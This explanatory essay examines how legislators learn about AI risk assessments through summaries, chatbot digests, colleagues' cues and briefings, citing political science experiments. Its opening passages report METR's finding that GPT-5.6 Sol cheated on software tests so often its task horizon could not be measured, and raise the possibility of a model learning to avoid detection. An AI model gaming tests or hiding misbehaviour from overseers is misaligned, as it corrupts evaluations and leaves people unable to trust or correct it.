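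Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first line would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The third would make it an enormous advance. An aide could defend either choice by pointing to METR's post, and a legislator who heard only one of them could demand an emergency hearing or drop the subject. Adding the confidence interval wouldn't solve the problem. The interval around 11.3 hours stops at 40, far below 270, because it is calculated with cheating attempts counted as failures.

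Journalists did better than this table might suggest, since none of the three headlines at Transformer, eWEEK and The Decoder contains a number of hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* treats the cheating as METR's key finding, while eWEEK's headline stresses the scoring rules. All three omit METR's overall judgment that the model's abilities in software and research are not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgment would make a dull headline, but it matters more to a legislator than any of the scores.

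A fair summary needs about two sentences: METR couldn't reliably measure how long a task the model can handle, because the answer depended on how METR treated cheating. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That summary contains no number, which is probably why a busy writer would be tempted to add one.

Even those two sentences omit what METR thought the cheating meant. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was open, because OpenAI had caught and reported incidents inside the company, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to avoid detection, but a legislator who tracked only the cheating rate from one summary to the next would take the fall as good news.

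The summary "an independent evaluator tested the model" is true, but it would also leave the legislator unaware of the terms of the evaluation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions because of that review, which both sides understood as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

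The summary that opens OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days after METR's post, does not mention METR's difficulty in measuring the model. The first of its "six most important things to know" covers the model's cyber abilities and its greater tendency to go beyond what the user intended. The next four describe OpenAI's safeguards and how it tested them, and in the last, OpenAI argues that broad access will make people safer. A company can reasonably explain its safeguards, and the first point includes an unflattering result. Still, a legislator who read only the summary would learn a good deal about OpenAI's precautions without learning that the measurement had failed.

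### Why legislators still need summaries

Summaries are still worth reading, because even one that leaves out a lot can convey more in total than a full report that few members read. In 2002, only a small minority of senators read the full report. If five of 100 senators would read a complete assessment, while 60 would read a good four-page summary and take in half of what mattered, the summary would convey six times as much in total. Those figures are made up, and the half that senators took in might not be the half they needed.

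Most legislators can't tell which parts of a 200-page report affect a decision, so they need a good summary by someone who knows the subject. A member without technical training who opens the full text at random may spend an hour on tests that don't matter. A summary also gives colleagues a common text to argue about. If ten members each read a different chapter of a system card, they may have trouble agreeing on what the card shows.

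This case depends on the quality of the summary, though. A misleading summary can do more harm than an unopened report, because its readers believe they know what the experts found. In October 2002, a senator who had read nothing at least had a reason to ask how much the agencies knew about Iraq's chemical weapons, while one who had read "a few hundred metric tons" might have thought the question was already answered.

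### Making summaries harder to distort

A US intelligence agency that can't persuade the others may write a dissent under its own name, so the reader sees who disagrees and why. This safeguard takes fairly little effort, though it makes the document longer and less tidy. But whoever writes the next version can cut the dissent. Kerr notes that the State Department's doubts about African uranium were missing from some later reports, including a CIA analysis in December 2002.

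Scientists working for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, write long reports and draft a Summary for Policymakers for each. Delegates from the member governments then meet and approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can object to wording that their chapters don't support. The summary includes confidence terms for the main findings and references to the relevant chapters. A government that has accepted every sentence will find it hard to dismiss the summary later.

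Approval of this kind takes days of negotiation and gives every government a chance to remove what it dislikes. After the 2014 session on how to limit climate change, Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that delegates had cut most of the summary's text on his subject. The scientists can stop governments from inserting false statements more easily than from deleting true ones, so the process protects the summary's accuracy better than its completeness.

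The IPCC's process would also be too slow for most system cards, because it runs in cycles of several years and a system card can be out of date in ten weeks. A smaller version might work, in which outside testers approve the sentences about their own results before a developer publishes its summary. For GPT-5.6 Sol the arrangement was reversed, and OpenAI had the right to review METR's text.

The International AI Safety Report presents its evidence at several lengths, with a short executive summary, a longer summary for policymakers, key points at the start of each section, and the full text. A legislator can stop after a few pages, while an aide who doubts a sentence can check the detailed version. Governments nominate experts who comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say, so they avoid the IPCC's negotiations.

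That independence also makes an unwelcome finding easier to ignore, because no government has agreed to the wording. The writers must also keep all the layers consistent, so a late change to one finding may mean rewriting it in several places. And layers help only readers who go past the first one. A member who reads only the executive summary has no reason to look further down for something it leaves out.

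### Summaries written by AI

Congressional offices can now shorten a document much faster by giving it to a chatbot. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are in use, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Both chambers also allow ChatGPT and Gemini, and the House allows Claude. Aides use them for tasks including speeches, amendments and hearing questions. Under House guidance, a chatbot may help to draft a bill but may not finalise it, and staff may not enter constituents' personal details. Most of the staff the reporters interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber punishing someone for breaking them.

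In the summer of 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with an AI-written summary that began mid-sentence and contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". A staff member had evidently pasted it in without reading the first line. Luna said that most staff use such tools, and she was right that her aide had broken no rule. This single case briefly drew attention because it was embarrassing. A cleanly pasted chatbot summary would leave no trace, so nobody can say how common they are.

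The best direct test comes from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), whose analysts write official summaries of bills and have fallen behind on them. Over two years, CRS tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills, and less than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Karen Donfried, its director, gave these figures to a House committee, whose members were "stunned", according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*.

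The 3% figure is a good reason not to trust an unchecked AI summary of a bill, but it is weak evidence of how well the best current models can summarise a system card. A summary can miss the standard for an official, neutral description of a bill and still be useful to an aide. FedScoop doesn't report which models CRS used, how it scored them, or how many first drafts by human analysts would pass the same test. Some of the models may have been two years old, which is a long time in this field. Donfried was also asking for $1.6 million a year for more specialised models and five technical staff, so she had a reason to stress how badly the general ones had done. CRS and the Library of Congress plan to test newer tools in fiscal 2027.

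*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when asked for accuracy, most of the models tended to turn limited findings into broader ones, for example by omitting that a result applied only to the people in the study. The odds of overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries written by humans.

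The newest models in that comparison, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5, date from early 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since, so the rates are probably out of date. But the newer models in the test generally did worse than the older ones, so this fault may not disappear as models become more capable. It would matter a great deal for AI assessments, where the limits of a test are often the most important part. A summary could easily turn "the model broke into a simulated network with no defenders" into "the model can break into networks".

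Citations may help, since a reader can click on one to check the source. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use them. The study gave 24 volunteers, aged 18 to 24, two AI bills that were new to them. Each person read a bill alone for three minutes, then explored it for nine minutes with an AI assistant whose answers linked to passages in the text. Many of the questions they asked afterwards were sensible, such as whom a bill covered, how its licensing would work and who would enforce it.

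Participants seldom used the citations to check the assistant's answers, though several said that having citations made them trust it more. One described the links as a way to verify its claims but admitted, "I have not checked the sources here." The assistant's suggested questions also influenced some of what people explored. The participants were young, unpaid volunteers in a session of under an hour, not legislators or aides with a vote coming up, and one expected to be more careful if the decision were real. But a congressional aide has less time per document than the experiment might suggest, and may be just as reassured by links.

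Checking every link lets a reader confirm what an answer says, but it can't reveal passages the software never found. In a separate test of 360 questions about AI policy documents, the software found on average 83% of the passages that Gaikwad and colleagues had marked as relevant. It missed some of the rest because it could return only 15 passages per question, and some questions needed more. An aide who asked a chatbot about METR's evaluation and got 11.3 hours, with a working link, could check the figure, find it correct and still not know about the other two.

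## How legislators decide without reading: staff, colleagues and parties

A legislator who has read neither an AI assessment nor its summary still has to vote. Instead of studying the matter, they can follow a trusted colleague, party or expert who knows more, which political scientists call cue-taking. Congress holds hundreds of recorded votes a year, many on subjects as obscure as driftnet fishing, so every member has to take cues some of the time.

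Cue-taking fails if every legislator follows colleagues and nobody has checked the text. In 1971 the Texas House of Representatives unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, better known as the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control and applied psychology". Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, recounts that the sponsor meant the resolution as a prank on his colleagues, who presumably assumed that somebody else had read it.

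### How much voting depends on cues

Legislators say that cues influence many of their votes. Zelizer reports that cues were important to 40% of votes in John Kingdon's interviews with members of Congress and to 75% in those by Donald Matthews and James Stimson (1975). These answers could overstate or understate the influence of cues. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer points out that a member may ask a friend for advice and then vote as he would have done anyway. Christian Fong, the other guest, thinks that members like to appear independent and well informed. If so, they may rely on cues more than they admit.

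Voting records have a different weakness. Legislators make friends with colleagues who think like them, so two friends who vote together may not have influenced each other at all. Seth Masket compared legislators at neighbouring desks in the California Assembly with other pairs, and his results imply that cues influence about 10% of votes. Other researchers have used neighbours whom the legislators didn't choose. Jon Rogowski and Betsy Sinclair took advantage of the random assignment of offices in Congress and found no cue-taking of any consequence. In Iceland, where members of parliament draw lots for their seats, Lowe and Jo found that neighbours from different parties were only 0.5 to 1 percentage point more likely to vote alike, and that the effect was gone the next year. Sitting together in the European Parliament made two members of the same party 7% less likely to disagree, according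 to Chicago Booth's *Does Where Politicians Sit Affect How They Vote?*

These effects are small, but a lottery rarely seats a legislator next to the person she would ask about a difficult bill. Fong's *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* studies expertise more directly. It uses 289 cases from 1979 to 2015 in which a member of Congress joined a committee mid-session because someone had died, resigned or moved, and then learned a lot about its subject. Fong paired each new committee member with colleagues who had often cosponsored the member's bills, which he took as a sign of trust. He compared each pair's votes before and after the change with those of a similar pair in which neither person was on the committee.

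The colleagues began to agree with the new committee member 2.9 percentage points more often on that committee's bills, or about four more votes per two-year Congress. They had already agreed 73.5% of the time, which limited how much agreement could rise. Fong also tested whether they were giving in to pressure. If they were, the effect should have been larger where the new committee member often cosponsored their bills and could threaten to stop, but it was no larger in those cases.

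Fong added up the cues from every expert an average legislator could follow and estimated that cue-taking accounts for 18.4% of all votes in Congress, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4% to 31.5%. The estimate assumes that each extra expert changes as many votes as the last. It may be too high, because a legislator who has heard from two members of a committee may have little to learn from a third. Fong thinks it could also be too low, because new committee members probably know less than long-serving ones.

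### Two experiments in shared offices

In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, Zelizer ran an experiment to test whether legislators take cues from each other. In 2015 and 2016 he worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of an unnamed southern state legislature. Each year he researched 16 bills about veterans' affairs and randomly chose which ones to brief each legislator on. A briefing consisted of a one-page report and a short conversation, and it raised a legislator's chance of cosponsoring the bill by about five percentage points.

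Most legislators in that state shared a suite with one or two colleagues, whom they could largely choose and who tended to be friends from their own party. Their assistants sat in a common room, where Zelizer had a desk and could hear how much of the office's business they discussed. Because he had assigned the briefings at random, it was also random whether a legislator's officemate had been briefed on a bill. If unbriefed legislators cosponsored a bill more often when their officemate had been briefed on it, the officemate must have influenced them.

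The officemates did cosponsor more often, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Zelizer wrote in an article for the London School of Economics that eight officemates followed for every ten legislators whom a report convinced. On the podcast he put the number at about six. The ratio is imprecise because it divides one uncertain estimate by another.

In Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials* (2018), the estimated spread of cues between officemates is 0.0 percentage points in the first experiment and 6.4 in the second. The two estimates come from different statistical models, and the second would be 18.0 without an adjustment for differences between bills and legislators. Pooling the experiments gives an estimate of 3.6 points, just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Cues therefore probably did spread, but anyone planning briefings on AI shouldn't count on eight followers for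 every ten legislators they persuade.

Cues also strengthened the effect of briefings. Legislators who had a briefing and whose officemate also had one became 12.1 percentage points more likely to cosponsor, which is more than the two separate effects combined. Perhaps the officemates discussed the bill, or perhaps a second person's interest convinced them that it was worth their attention. Briefing two members who work closely together may therefore achieve more than briefing two who never speak.

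The effect spread slowly to officemates. Zelizer gave out his reports between weeks five and eight of the legislature's sessions, which last about 14 weeks. Support among recipients began to rise around week eight or nine, but support among their officemates rose only around week ten or even week twelve. He thinks the officemates watched which position their colleagues took and copied it. A delay of several weeks would be awkward for AI, because system cards soon go out of date.

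How far these findings apply to AI depends on the question. Veterans' bills are popular with both parties, and state legislators have few staff to help them. Zelizer expects much weaker effects when an issue is contested, members have already thought about it, and their party and constituents are pressing them. Whether to regulate AI at all is now such an issue. But hardly any members of Congress have a fixed view on how a developer should report an inconclusive test result, so they may still welcome a colleague's advice on details like that.

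### When relying on others works

Following someone else's judgment is reasonable if that person knows more than you do and either wants roughly what you want or would face consequences for misleading you. You also have to be able to recognize such a person.

The pairs in Fong's study did well on all of these criteria. One member of each pair knew the subject from committee work, and committee membership is public. Regular cosponsorship showed that the two liked similar legislation. It also gave the expert a reason to be honest, because a sponsor who misleads a regular cosponsor may lose an ally. The senators who relied on the administration's briefings about Iraq were in a worse position, because their briefers knew more than they did but wanted a particular vote.

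Many of the people who know most about AI work for the companies that a law would regulate. A developer has the complete test records and the staff who ran the tests, while outsiders see what it agrees to show them. METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol only under a non-disclosure agreement. An independent scientist can often study a drug or a pesticide without the manufacturer's help, but needs the developer's help to examine an unreleased model.

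A company shares some of a legislator's aims, such as avoiding a disaster, but it also wants to sell its model and would bear much of the cost of a strict rule. Fong said on the Niskanen Center podcast that lobbyists have plenty of room to inform members about obscure subjects, provided members can trust them to reach the conclusion that members would reach themselves if they became experts. That is a lot to expect from a company lobbying about its own regulation. The company has a reason not to lie, because it will need Congress again and knowingly false testimony is a crime, but it risks much less by leaving something out, since few outsiders would know what was missing.

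Knowing whether a claim serves the company's interest helps a little in judging it. When Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", it admitted something unwelcome to a business, which is easier to believe than a reassurance would have been. But a company can also benefit from warning that its model is dangerously capable, because customers and investors learn from the warning that the model is capable.

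In Zelizer's second experiment, a disabled veteran who ran his own interest group gave some of the briefings, using the same background material. Zelizer estimated that these briefings raised cosponsorship by 0.7 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Legislators may have discounted what the veteran told them because he clearly wanted the bills to pass. However, he was only one advocate, and Zelizer didn't watch the meetings, so he can't say whether the veteran kept to the material or even whether all the meetings took place.

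Experts are also hard to recognise in a field where they disagree. Anthropic and Zvi Mowshowitz drew opposite conclusions from the same confidence interval about the speed of AI progress, and a legislator without training in statistics can't tell who is right from how confident each sounds. Membership of the relevant committee is a good sign that a colleague knows about tax or fisheries, but a weaker sign of knowledge about AI, because many committees share the subject.

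The table gives a rough judgment of the people a member of Congress might ask about an AI assessment.

| Whom the member asks | Knows more? | Shares the member's aims or pays for misleading? | Easy to recognise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Yes, usually more than anyone | Partly, but omissions are hard to catch | Yes |
| Outside evaluator | Yes, within the access it gets | Mostly, though it needs the developer's cooperation | Mainly to specialists |
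| Member's own aide | Sometimes | Yes, because the member can dismiss the aide | Yes |
| Colleague who follows AI | Often | Yes, if the two work together regularly | Yes, after a while in Congress |
| CRS or GAO analyst | Often, but without the developer's records | Yes, since both agencies serve both parties | Yes |
| Party leader | Not usually | On party goals, but not always on the member's own | Yes |

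A member's aide has every reason to be loyal but may not understand the tests. Outside evaluators do understand them but are strangers to the member, so an aide who knows which evaluators to call can supply most of what the member lacks.

### The help that Congress has

Members of Congress have personal staff, who deal with everything from constituents' problems to floor votes, and committees have their own staff, who tend to specialise. Much of the cue-taking in Congress may happen between aides. Fong, who once worked for Senator Mike Lee on banking, trade and the budget, told the Niskanen Center that he always read the bills himself, but also called Senator Pat Toomey's staff in case they had noticed something he hadn't. Other offices relied on Lee's health-care aides in the same way. If one aide reads a system card properly, several senators could benefit without knowing where the advice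 came from.

Staff are short of time too, and many don't work in Washington. The share based there, rather than in the member's home state or district, fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to about half by the late 2010s. An aide who answers letters about pensions in a district office is unlikely to read a risk assessment.

Members of Congress lack the time and resources to understand and deliberate on legislation, according to *State of the Congress* (2017), a survey of senior staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan non-profit. Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* reports that only 6% of the staffers were very satisfied with members' time and resources, another 18% were somewhat satisfied, and 62% were dissatisfied. The staffers were more satisfied with the knowledge and skills that staff had to support members, with about 55% at least somewhat satisfied,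 but only 15% were very satisfied.

The Congressional Management Foundation surveyed senior staff again in late 2023 and reported in a statement that 81% thought Congress was not working as a democratic legislature should. It also found that many measures of Congress's capacity had improved since early 2022, so the 2017 figures may now be too gloomy. The comparison with 2022 is shaky, though, because the two surveys selected staff differently. The survey for *State of the Congress 2022* (2022) went to 128 staffers chosen because their peers respected them. For *State of the Congress 2024* (2024), the foundation invited more than 2,700 people and 138 took part. With about 5% responding, the later result may mostly reflect who felt strongly enough to answer. Staff who want a larger budget also have a reason to describe Congress as overstretched.

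Two agencies can do some of the reading for members. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from members and their staff and writes neutral reports for them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes and also assesses new technologies. Neither agency sells AI, and members of both parties already use them. But their analysts must rely mainly on what developers and government testers release.

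Congress used to have a third agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied scientific questions for committees. It had its own experts and a governing board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and some people now want to bring it back. A similar office could give members an expert source with no product to defend. OTA studies often took more than a year, which would be fine for a question such as how the government should test AI models, but far too slow for a single system card. They were also long, so a busy member would still have needed someone to explain them.

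### Leaders and party labels

Party leaders are an important source of cues. James Curry argues in his book *Legislating in the Dark* that leaders can make members more dependent on them by controlling what members know. According to Zelizer's summary of the book for the Niskanen Center, leaders deliberately keep ordinary members uninformed so that the information they share has more influence.

Short notice can make legislators depend on party leaders. In 2017 Senator Jon Tester, a Democrat, complained that he had received a 479-page tax bill a few hours before the vote. Reading it at two minutes a page would have taken him 16 hours. A member in that position can vote no on principle or follow somebody who has seen an earlier draft, and that person probably works with the leadership. However, complaints about haste tend to depend on which party is in charge. Zelizer notes that Mitch McConnell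 and Dean Heller, both Republicans, protested about the process or the lack of time when Democrats passed their health-care law under Obama, and then voted for the hurried tax bill.

A cue also tends to cover a whole bill, so a legislator who follows it can miss individual provisions. The party cue that Marjorie Taylor Greene followed on the 2025 budget bill may have been a good guide to most of it, but she didn't learn from it that the bill contained a ban on state AI laws. To avoid this, a legislator has to ask a colleague what a bill does as well as how to vote.

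Party labels also affect which ideas legislators want to hear about. Miguel Pereira worked with a non-profit that was promoting new policies to local elected officials in the United States. He randomly varied whether a policy's endorsement came from politicians in the official's own party, the other party or both. According to Poliscidata's summary, *Legislators' Interest in Policy Varies by Party Endorsement*, officials were more interested if their own party had endorsed the policy, even in competitive districts, and bipartisan endorsements drew less interest than endorsements from one party.

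This suggests that inviting speakers from both parties may not attract members to an AI briefing. But Pereira measured interest among local officials, who may know very little about a policy beyond who supports it, and officials who show more interest in a policy don't necessarily adopt it.

Fong found a different pattern in Congress, where cues crossed party lines. When a trusted member of the other party joined a committee, agreement on its bills rose by 4.5 percentage points. The rise for a trusted member of the same party was 1.4 points, too small to rule out chance. Fong's explanation is that colleagues in a legislator's own party add little because their advice usually matches the party's, while colleagues from the other party are more likely to know something new. Both findings could hold if party labels matter less between people who have worked together for years than between strangers.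 In that case, a Republican senator might ignore a Democratic group's report on an AI model but listen to a Democratic colleague who had read it.

### Is one informed member per committee enough?

If cues spread this well, perhaps only a few legislators need to understand AI assessments. One well-informed member on each relevant committee could advise the rest, and nobody would have to persuade all 535 members of Congress to read 210 pages. Fong's results support part of this view. He argues that Congress can make well-informed decisions collectively even if most members are not experts on any given question. He also found that members' influence didn't fall after they left a committee, which suggests that colleagues value a general grasp of a subject. If so, a member could be useful without reading every new system card, although even a general grasp of AI could go out of date quickly.

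But legislators differ widely in how many colleagues follow them. In Fong's data, 20% of legislators received 67% of the connections, and 35% received none. If a committee picked its informed member at random, there would be about a one in three chance that no colleague regularly followed that member. If it picked two, the chance that neither had a regular follower would be about one in eight. A committee could do better by choosing someone whose bills attract many cosponsors, but well-connected members are often the busiest and may be less willing to spend seven hours on a technical document. Cosponsorship is also an imperfect measure of influence, since a member whose bills attract few cosponsors may still have friends who listen.

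Legislators still take cues from colleagues in the other party when they have a connection to them, but these connections have become rarer since 2010, so a single informed Democrat would now reach fewer Republicans. That is a good reason to want at least one informed member from each party on a committee.

The Iraq vote shows a further risk of relying on one informed member. The Senate had several in 2002, and they disagreed. A Democratic colleague who followed Bob Graham would have voted against the war, and one who followed Jay Rockefeller would have voted for it. If only Rockefeller had read the document, the others would have had no sign from within the committee that a careful reader could reach a different conclusion. Colleagues who rely on a single reader also won't notice if she misunderstands a finding. One informed member per committee is much better than none, but two who don't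 always agree would be safer, especially if each has an aide who has also read the document.

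## What field experiments show about briefing legislators

Even a committee's best-informed member relies on others to learn about an AI model, and most legislators will get a short briefing rather than spend seven hours reading a system card. The best experimental evidence on whether briefings change what legislators do concerns veterans' benefits in one American state. The one experiment on AI measured whether legislative offices clicked on links or signed up for a webinar.

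### One extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators

Zelizer ran his first experiment on briefings about veterans' bills in 2015, with 76 of the 99 members of the state's lower house and 16 pending bills. He randomly chose four of the bills for each member, then spent about 15 minutes explaining them using one-page reports.

One bill concerned students training to be military officers. Their state scholarship stopped after a set number of credit hours, and their compulsory military courses counted toward that limit, so they could lose two semesters of funding. Zelizer's page set out the existing law, the problem, the proposed exemption and its cost of more than $200,000 a year. He named the sponsors but didn't discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted, and he told members that the caucus had endorsed none of the bills. The members didn't know that he would later check which bills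 they had cosponsored, so they had no reason to sign just to please a researcher.

Each of the 76 members received a briefing on four of the 16 bills and none on the other 12, so each member served as their own comparison. This produced 1,216 pairs of member and bill, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. Members cosponsored the bill in 13.5% of the pairs with a briefing (41 of 304) and 8.1% of those without one (74 of 912). After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimated that a briefing raised the cosponsorship rate by 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4.

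The published article, Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), describes this as a 60% increase. That is correct, because 5.0 is about 60% of 8.1, but it makes the effect sound larger than it is. An increase of five percentage points means that someone would have to brief about 20 legislators on a bill to gain one more cosponsor, and one or two of the 20 would have signed anyway. Given the confidence interval, the number of legislators to brief could be as low as 12 or as high as 62.

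The briefings took only about 19 hours of conversation in total, plus the time spent researching the bills. Members signed 41 times in the 304 pairs with a briefing, compared with about 25 expected at the baseline rate, so the briefings produced roughly 16 extra cosponsorships. On the Niskanen Center podcast, Zelizer called the effect relatively modest and said a much larger one would have made him a little suspicious.

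If the effect were the same in the US House of Representatives, briefing all 435 members on an AI bill would add about 22 cosponsors. That might persuade a committee chair to take the bill seriously, but it is far fewer than the 218 votes needed for a majority. The effect could well be smaller in Congress, where members have more staff to tell them what a bill does.

All 76 legislators Zelizer asked for a meeting agreed to one, which is arguably as striking as the effect on cosponsorship. He briefed 74 in person and one by phone, and the last sent an assistant. Only 43 members of Congress asked to see the draft Pacific trade agreement in three years. Legislators seem much more willing to accept a personal offer of a 15-minute briefing than to read a document in a guarded room, at least state legislators with little staff support. Zelizer found that they were more willing to accept information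 than to admit what they didn't know, but he didn't test what they understood or remembered.

### A briefing that lowered support

One of the 16 bills had a drafting error so serious that powerful lobbyists opposed it, and Zelizer criticized the bill in his briefings. Of the legislators he briefed on it, about 62% cosponsored it and 76% voted for it, compared with 78% and 93% of those he hadn't briefed.

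This is the experiment's only evidence about votes, because no other bill drew opposing votes, and it is weak. The percentages imply that five of the 21 briefed legislators withheld a yes vote, compared with four of the 55 others. If briefed members had behaved like the rest, one or two would have done so, so the result depends on three or four people. Zelizer tested only for a fall in support, and the result would probably have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance if he had tested for a change in either direction. He also acknowledges that a researcher who picks out one bill afterwards can easily mistake chance for a pattern.

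The sponsor corrected the error after the briefings but before the vote, so the briefed legislators held back from a bill that no longer had the flaw. Zelizer finds it reassuring that legislators respond to a bill's quality as well as to party and ideology, which is fair, but these legislators may have been responding to an earlier draft. The same could easily happen with AI. A senator who hears in September that a model often escapes from its test environment may still believe it in December, when the developer has replaced the model with one that rarely does. Whoever gives such a briefing should plan to correct it later.

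The flawed bill also distorts the average, because it drew almost half of all the cosponsorships in the experiment and was the only bill that Zelizer's briefings criticised. Legislators cosponsored the other 15 bills 3.6% of the time without a briefing and 9.9% of the time with one. These rates are a simple calculation from the dissertation's figures, without Zelizer's statistical adjustments, but they suggest that a favourable briefing on an ordinary bill nearly tripled a low rate of cosponsorship.

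### Why the briefings worked

Zelizer's comparison of bills that reached the floor with those that didn't is decent evidence that the content of the briefings mattered, and not just the reminder that a bill existed. Briefings raised cosponsorship by 5.8 points for the six bills that reached the floor and by 5.2 points for the rest. Every member must have known about those six bills by the time of the vote, so a mere reminder should have made little difference to their cosponsorship. However, a legislator can know that a bill exists without ever having looked at it.

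Legislators in this state also had unusually few sources of information about veterans' bills other than an intern's one-page report. None of the legislature's 579 registered lobbyists represented a veterans' group, and the legislature had closed its joint committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier. The median member of the lower house cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills in the last session before the closure and 4.7% in the next, with no similar fall for bills on other subjects.

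Members of Congress hear about AI from many sources. A talk on one specific evaluation would fill a gap more like this one than a general talk on whether AI is dangerous would, because few members would have heard the details elsewhere.

The briefings may also have worked mainly on legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer estimated each member's inclination from how many of the sponsor's other bills the member had cosponsored. A briefing made hardly any difference to members who had little in common with the sponsor. At the average level of similarity, members signed 10.7% of the time with a briefing and 5.1% without one, and the gap was wider among members more similar to the sponsor. He concluded that information increased polarization, because it led likely supporters to sign but had little effect on unlikely ones.

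That conclusion is less certain than the average effect. The pattern was clear when Zelizer measured similarity with records from the same session, which the briefings could have affected. It was weaker, and could have been chance, when he used records from the previous session. If the pattern is real, a briefing on AI risk would mostly turn worried legislators into cosponsors and do little to worry the rest. That might satisfy a bill's sponsor, but it would not bring the two sides together.

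The veterans' briefings also differed from an AI risk assessment in that each one explained a particular bill, so a member who liked what he heard knew what to sign. A system card describes a danger without proposing a legislative remedy. After a briefing on one, a legislator could be convinced that a model can help attackers break into company networks and still not know which of several bills would address the problem.

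### Discussion among colleagues

Zelizer also tested what happens when legislators explain bills to each other. Members of a bipartisan caucus for first-term legislators each suggested at least two of their own bills, and caucus staff randomly picked one of each member's bills for that member to present at a meeting. One bill would have let buses drive on highway shoulders to avoid traffic jams, and its sponsor described how another state had done this safely. Members learned which bill they would present only after the meeting began, so the choice of bill couldn't affect who came. Seven of the 16 members stayed away, which removed 20 of the 45 bills from the experiment.

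Discussion seemed to increase cosponsorship most across party lines. Legislators from the other party cosponsored 3.9% of the bills that the caucus hadn't discussed, and discussion raised this rate by 4.4 percentage points. It had no effect on legislators from the sponsor's own party. Zelizer suggested that members know less about the other party's bills and so have more to learn. If that is right, a bipartisan meeting would be the best place to present an AI evaluation.

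That result didn't hold up well, however. Zelizer ran two such experiments in successive years and published them together in 2022. In the combined data, the effects were similar within and across parties, according to PoliSciData's summary of the article, *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*. Caucus members supported the discussed bills about twice as much as those that weren't discussed.

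Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023), in *Talking*, independently checked these results for the Institute for Replication, which reruns published social science research. They got the same figures from Zelizer's data. Discussion raised cosponsorship by 4.9 percentage points among legislators who attended the meetings and by 2.0 points among all legislators. Only two of the nine comparisons in the original article were statistically significant, and both involved people who attended the meetings.

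In their reanalysis, Lee-Whiting and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty in several other ways, most importantly by grouping the decisions by bill. The data contain 6,633 decisions by legislators, but Zelizer randomised bills, of which there were far fewer. If a discussed bill happens to be popular, dozens of legislators will sign it, and a calculation that treats their decisions as independent will make the result look too certain. With the decisions grouped by bill, three of the nine comparisons were significant. One of the three has exactly the same margin of error as before the grouping, which looks like a copying mistake. The other two again involve only people who attended.

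Lee-Whiting and colleagues concluded that Zelizer's findings are robust. Discussion probably did increase support among the legislators who attended, but the evidence is too weak to say whether it affected those who stayed away. Members picked bills they thought suitable for a bipartisan audience, and the press mostly ignored the meetings. An AI safety bill might get a calm hearing in such a setting, but only as long as people outside weren't paying attention.

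It is unknown whether discussion changed what became law. In the first experiment, 29% of the undiscussed bills passed. The rate for discussed bills was five points lower, but with only 25 bills, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 40 points to a rise of about 30. PoliSciData's title, "Bills Rarely Change", is therefore misleading, and its summary says the experiments were too small to detect such effects.

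The evidence on votes is also shaky. In the first experiment, legislators from the other party voted for 63% of undiscussed bills and 73% of discussed ones. Zelizer's adjustment for ideology raised the estimated effect from 10 percentage points to 35. This estimate warrants caution because only eight bills reached a vote and the adjustment more than tripled it. Lee-Whiting and colleagues didn't rerun the voting analysis.

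One bill outside the random draw shows that a cosponsor's signature may not mean lasting support. A first-term Democrat presented the caucus with a bill to have parents use booster seats for children up to age 12. He won a Republican cosponsor, and both chambers passed the bill, with most House Republicans in favour. Then Tea Party activists attacked it as government interference, and conservative radio took up the story. Legislators recalled the bill from the governor's desk and killed it, and the Republican withdrew his cosponsorship. Other legislators punished the sponsor by removing their names from his other bills. The caucus had discussed the policy but had not anticipated the political reaction. A briefing on AI could have the same weakness if it explains the danger well but leaves members unprepared for how voters or industry will react.

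### Lobbyists and staff

Zelizer shared the work of his second briefing experiment, in 2016, with a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports this experiment and three others, in which professional lobbyists for colleges contacted legislators in a north-eastern state.

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. In this analysis, the veteran's briefings lowered cosponsorship by 1.2 percentage points, though the true effect could range from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three. The veteran reported meeting 22 of the 24 legislators on his list.

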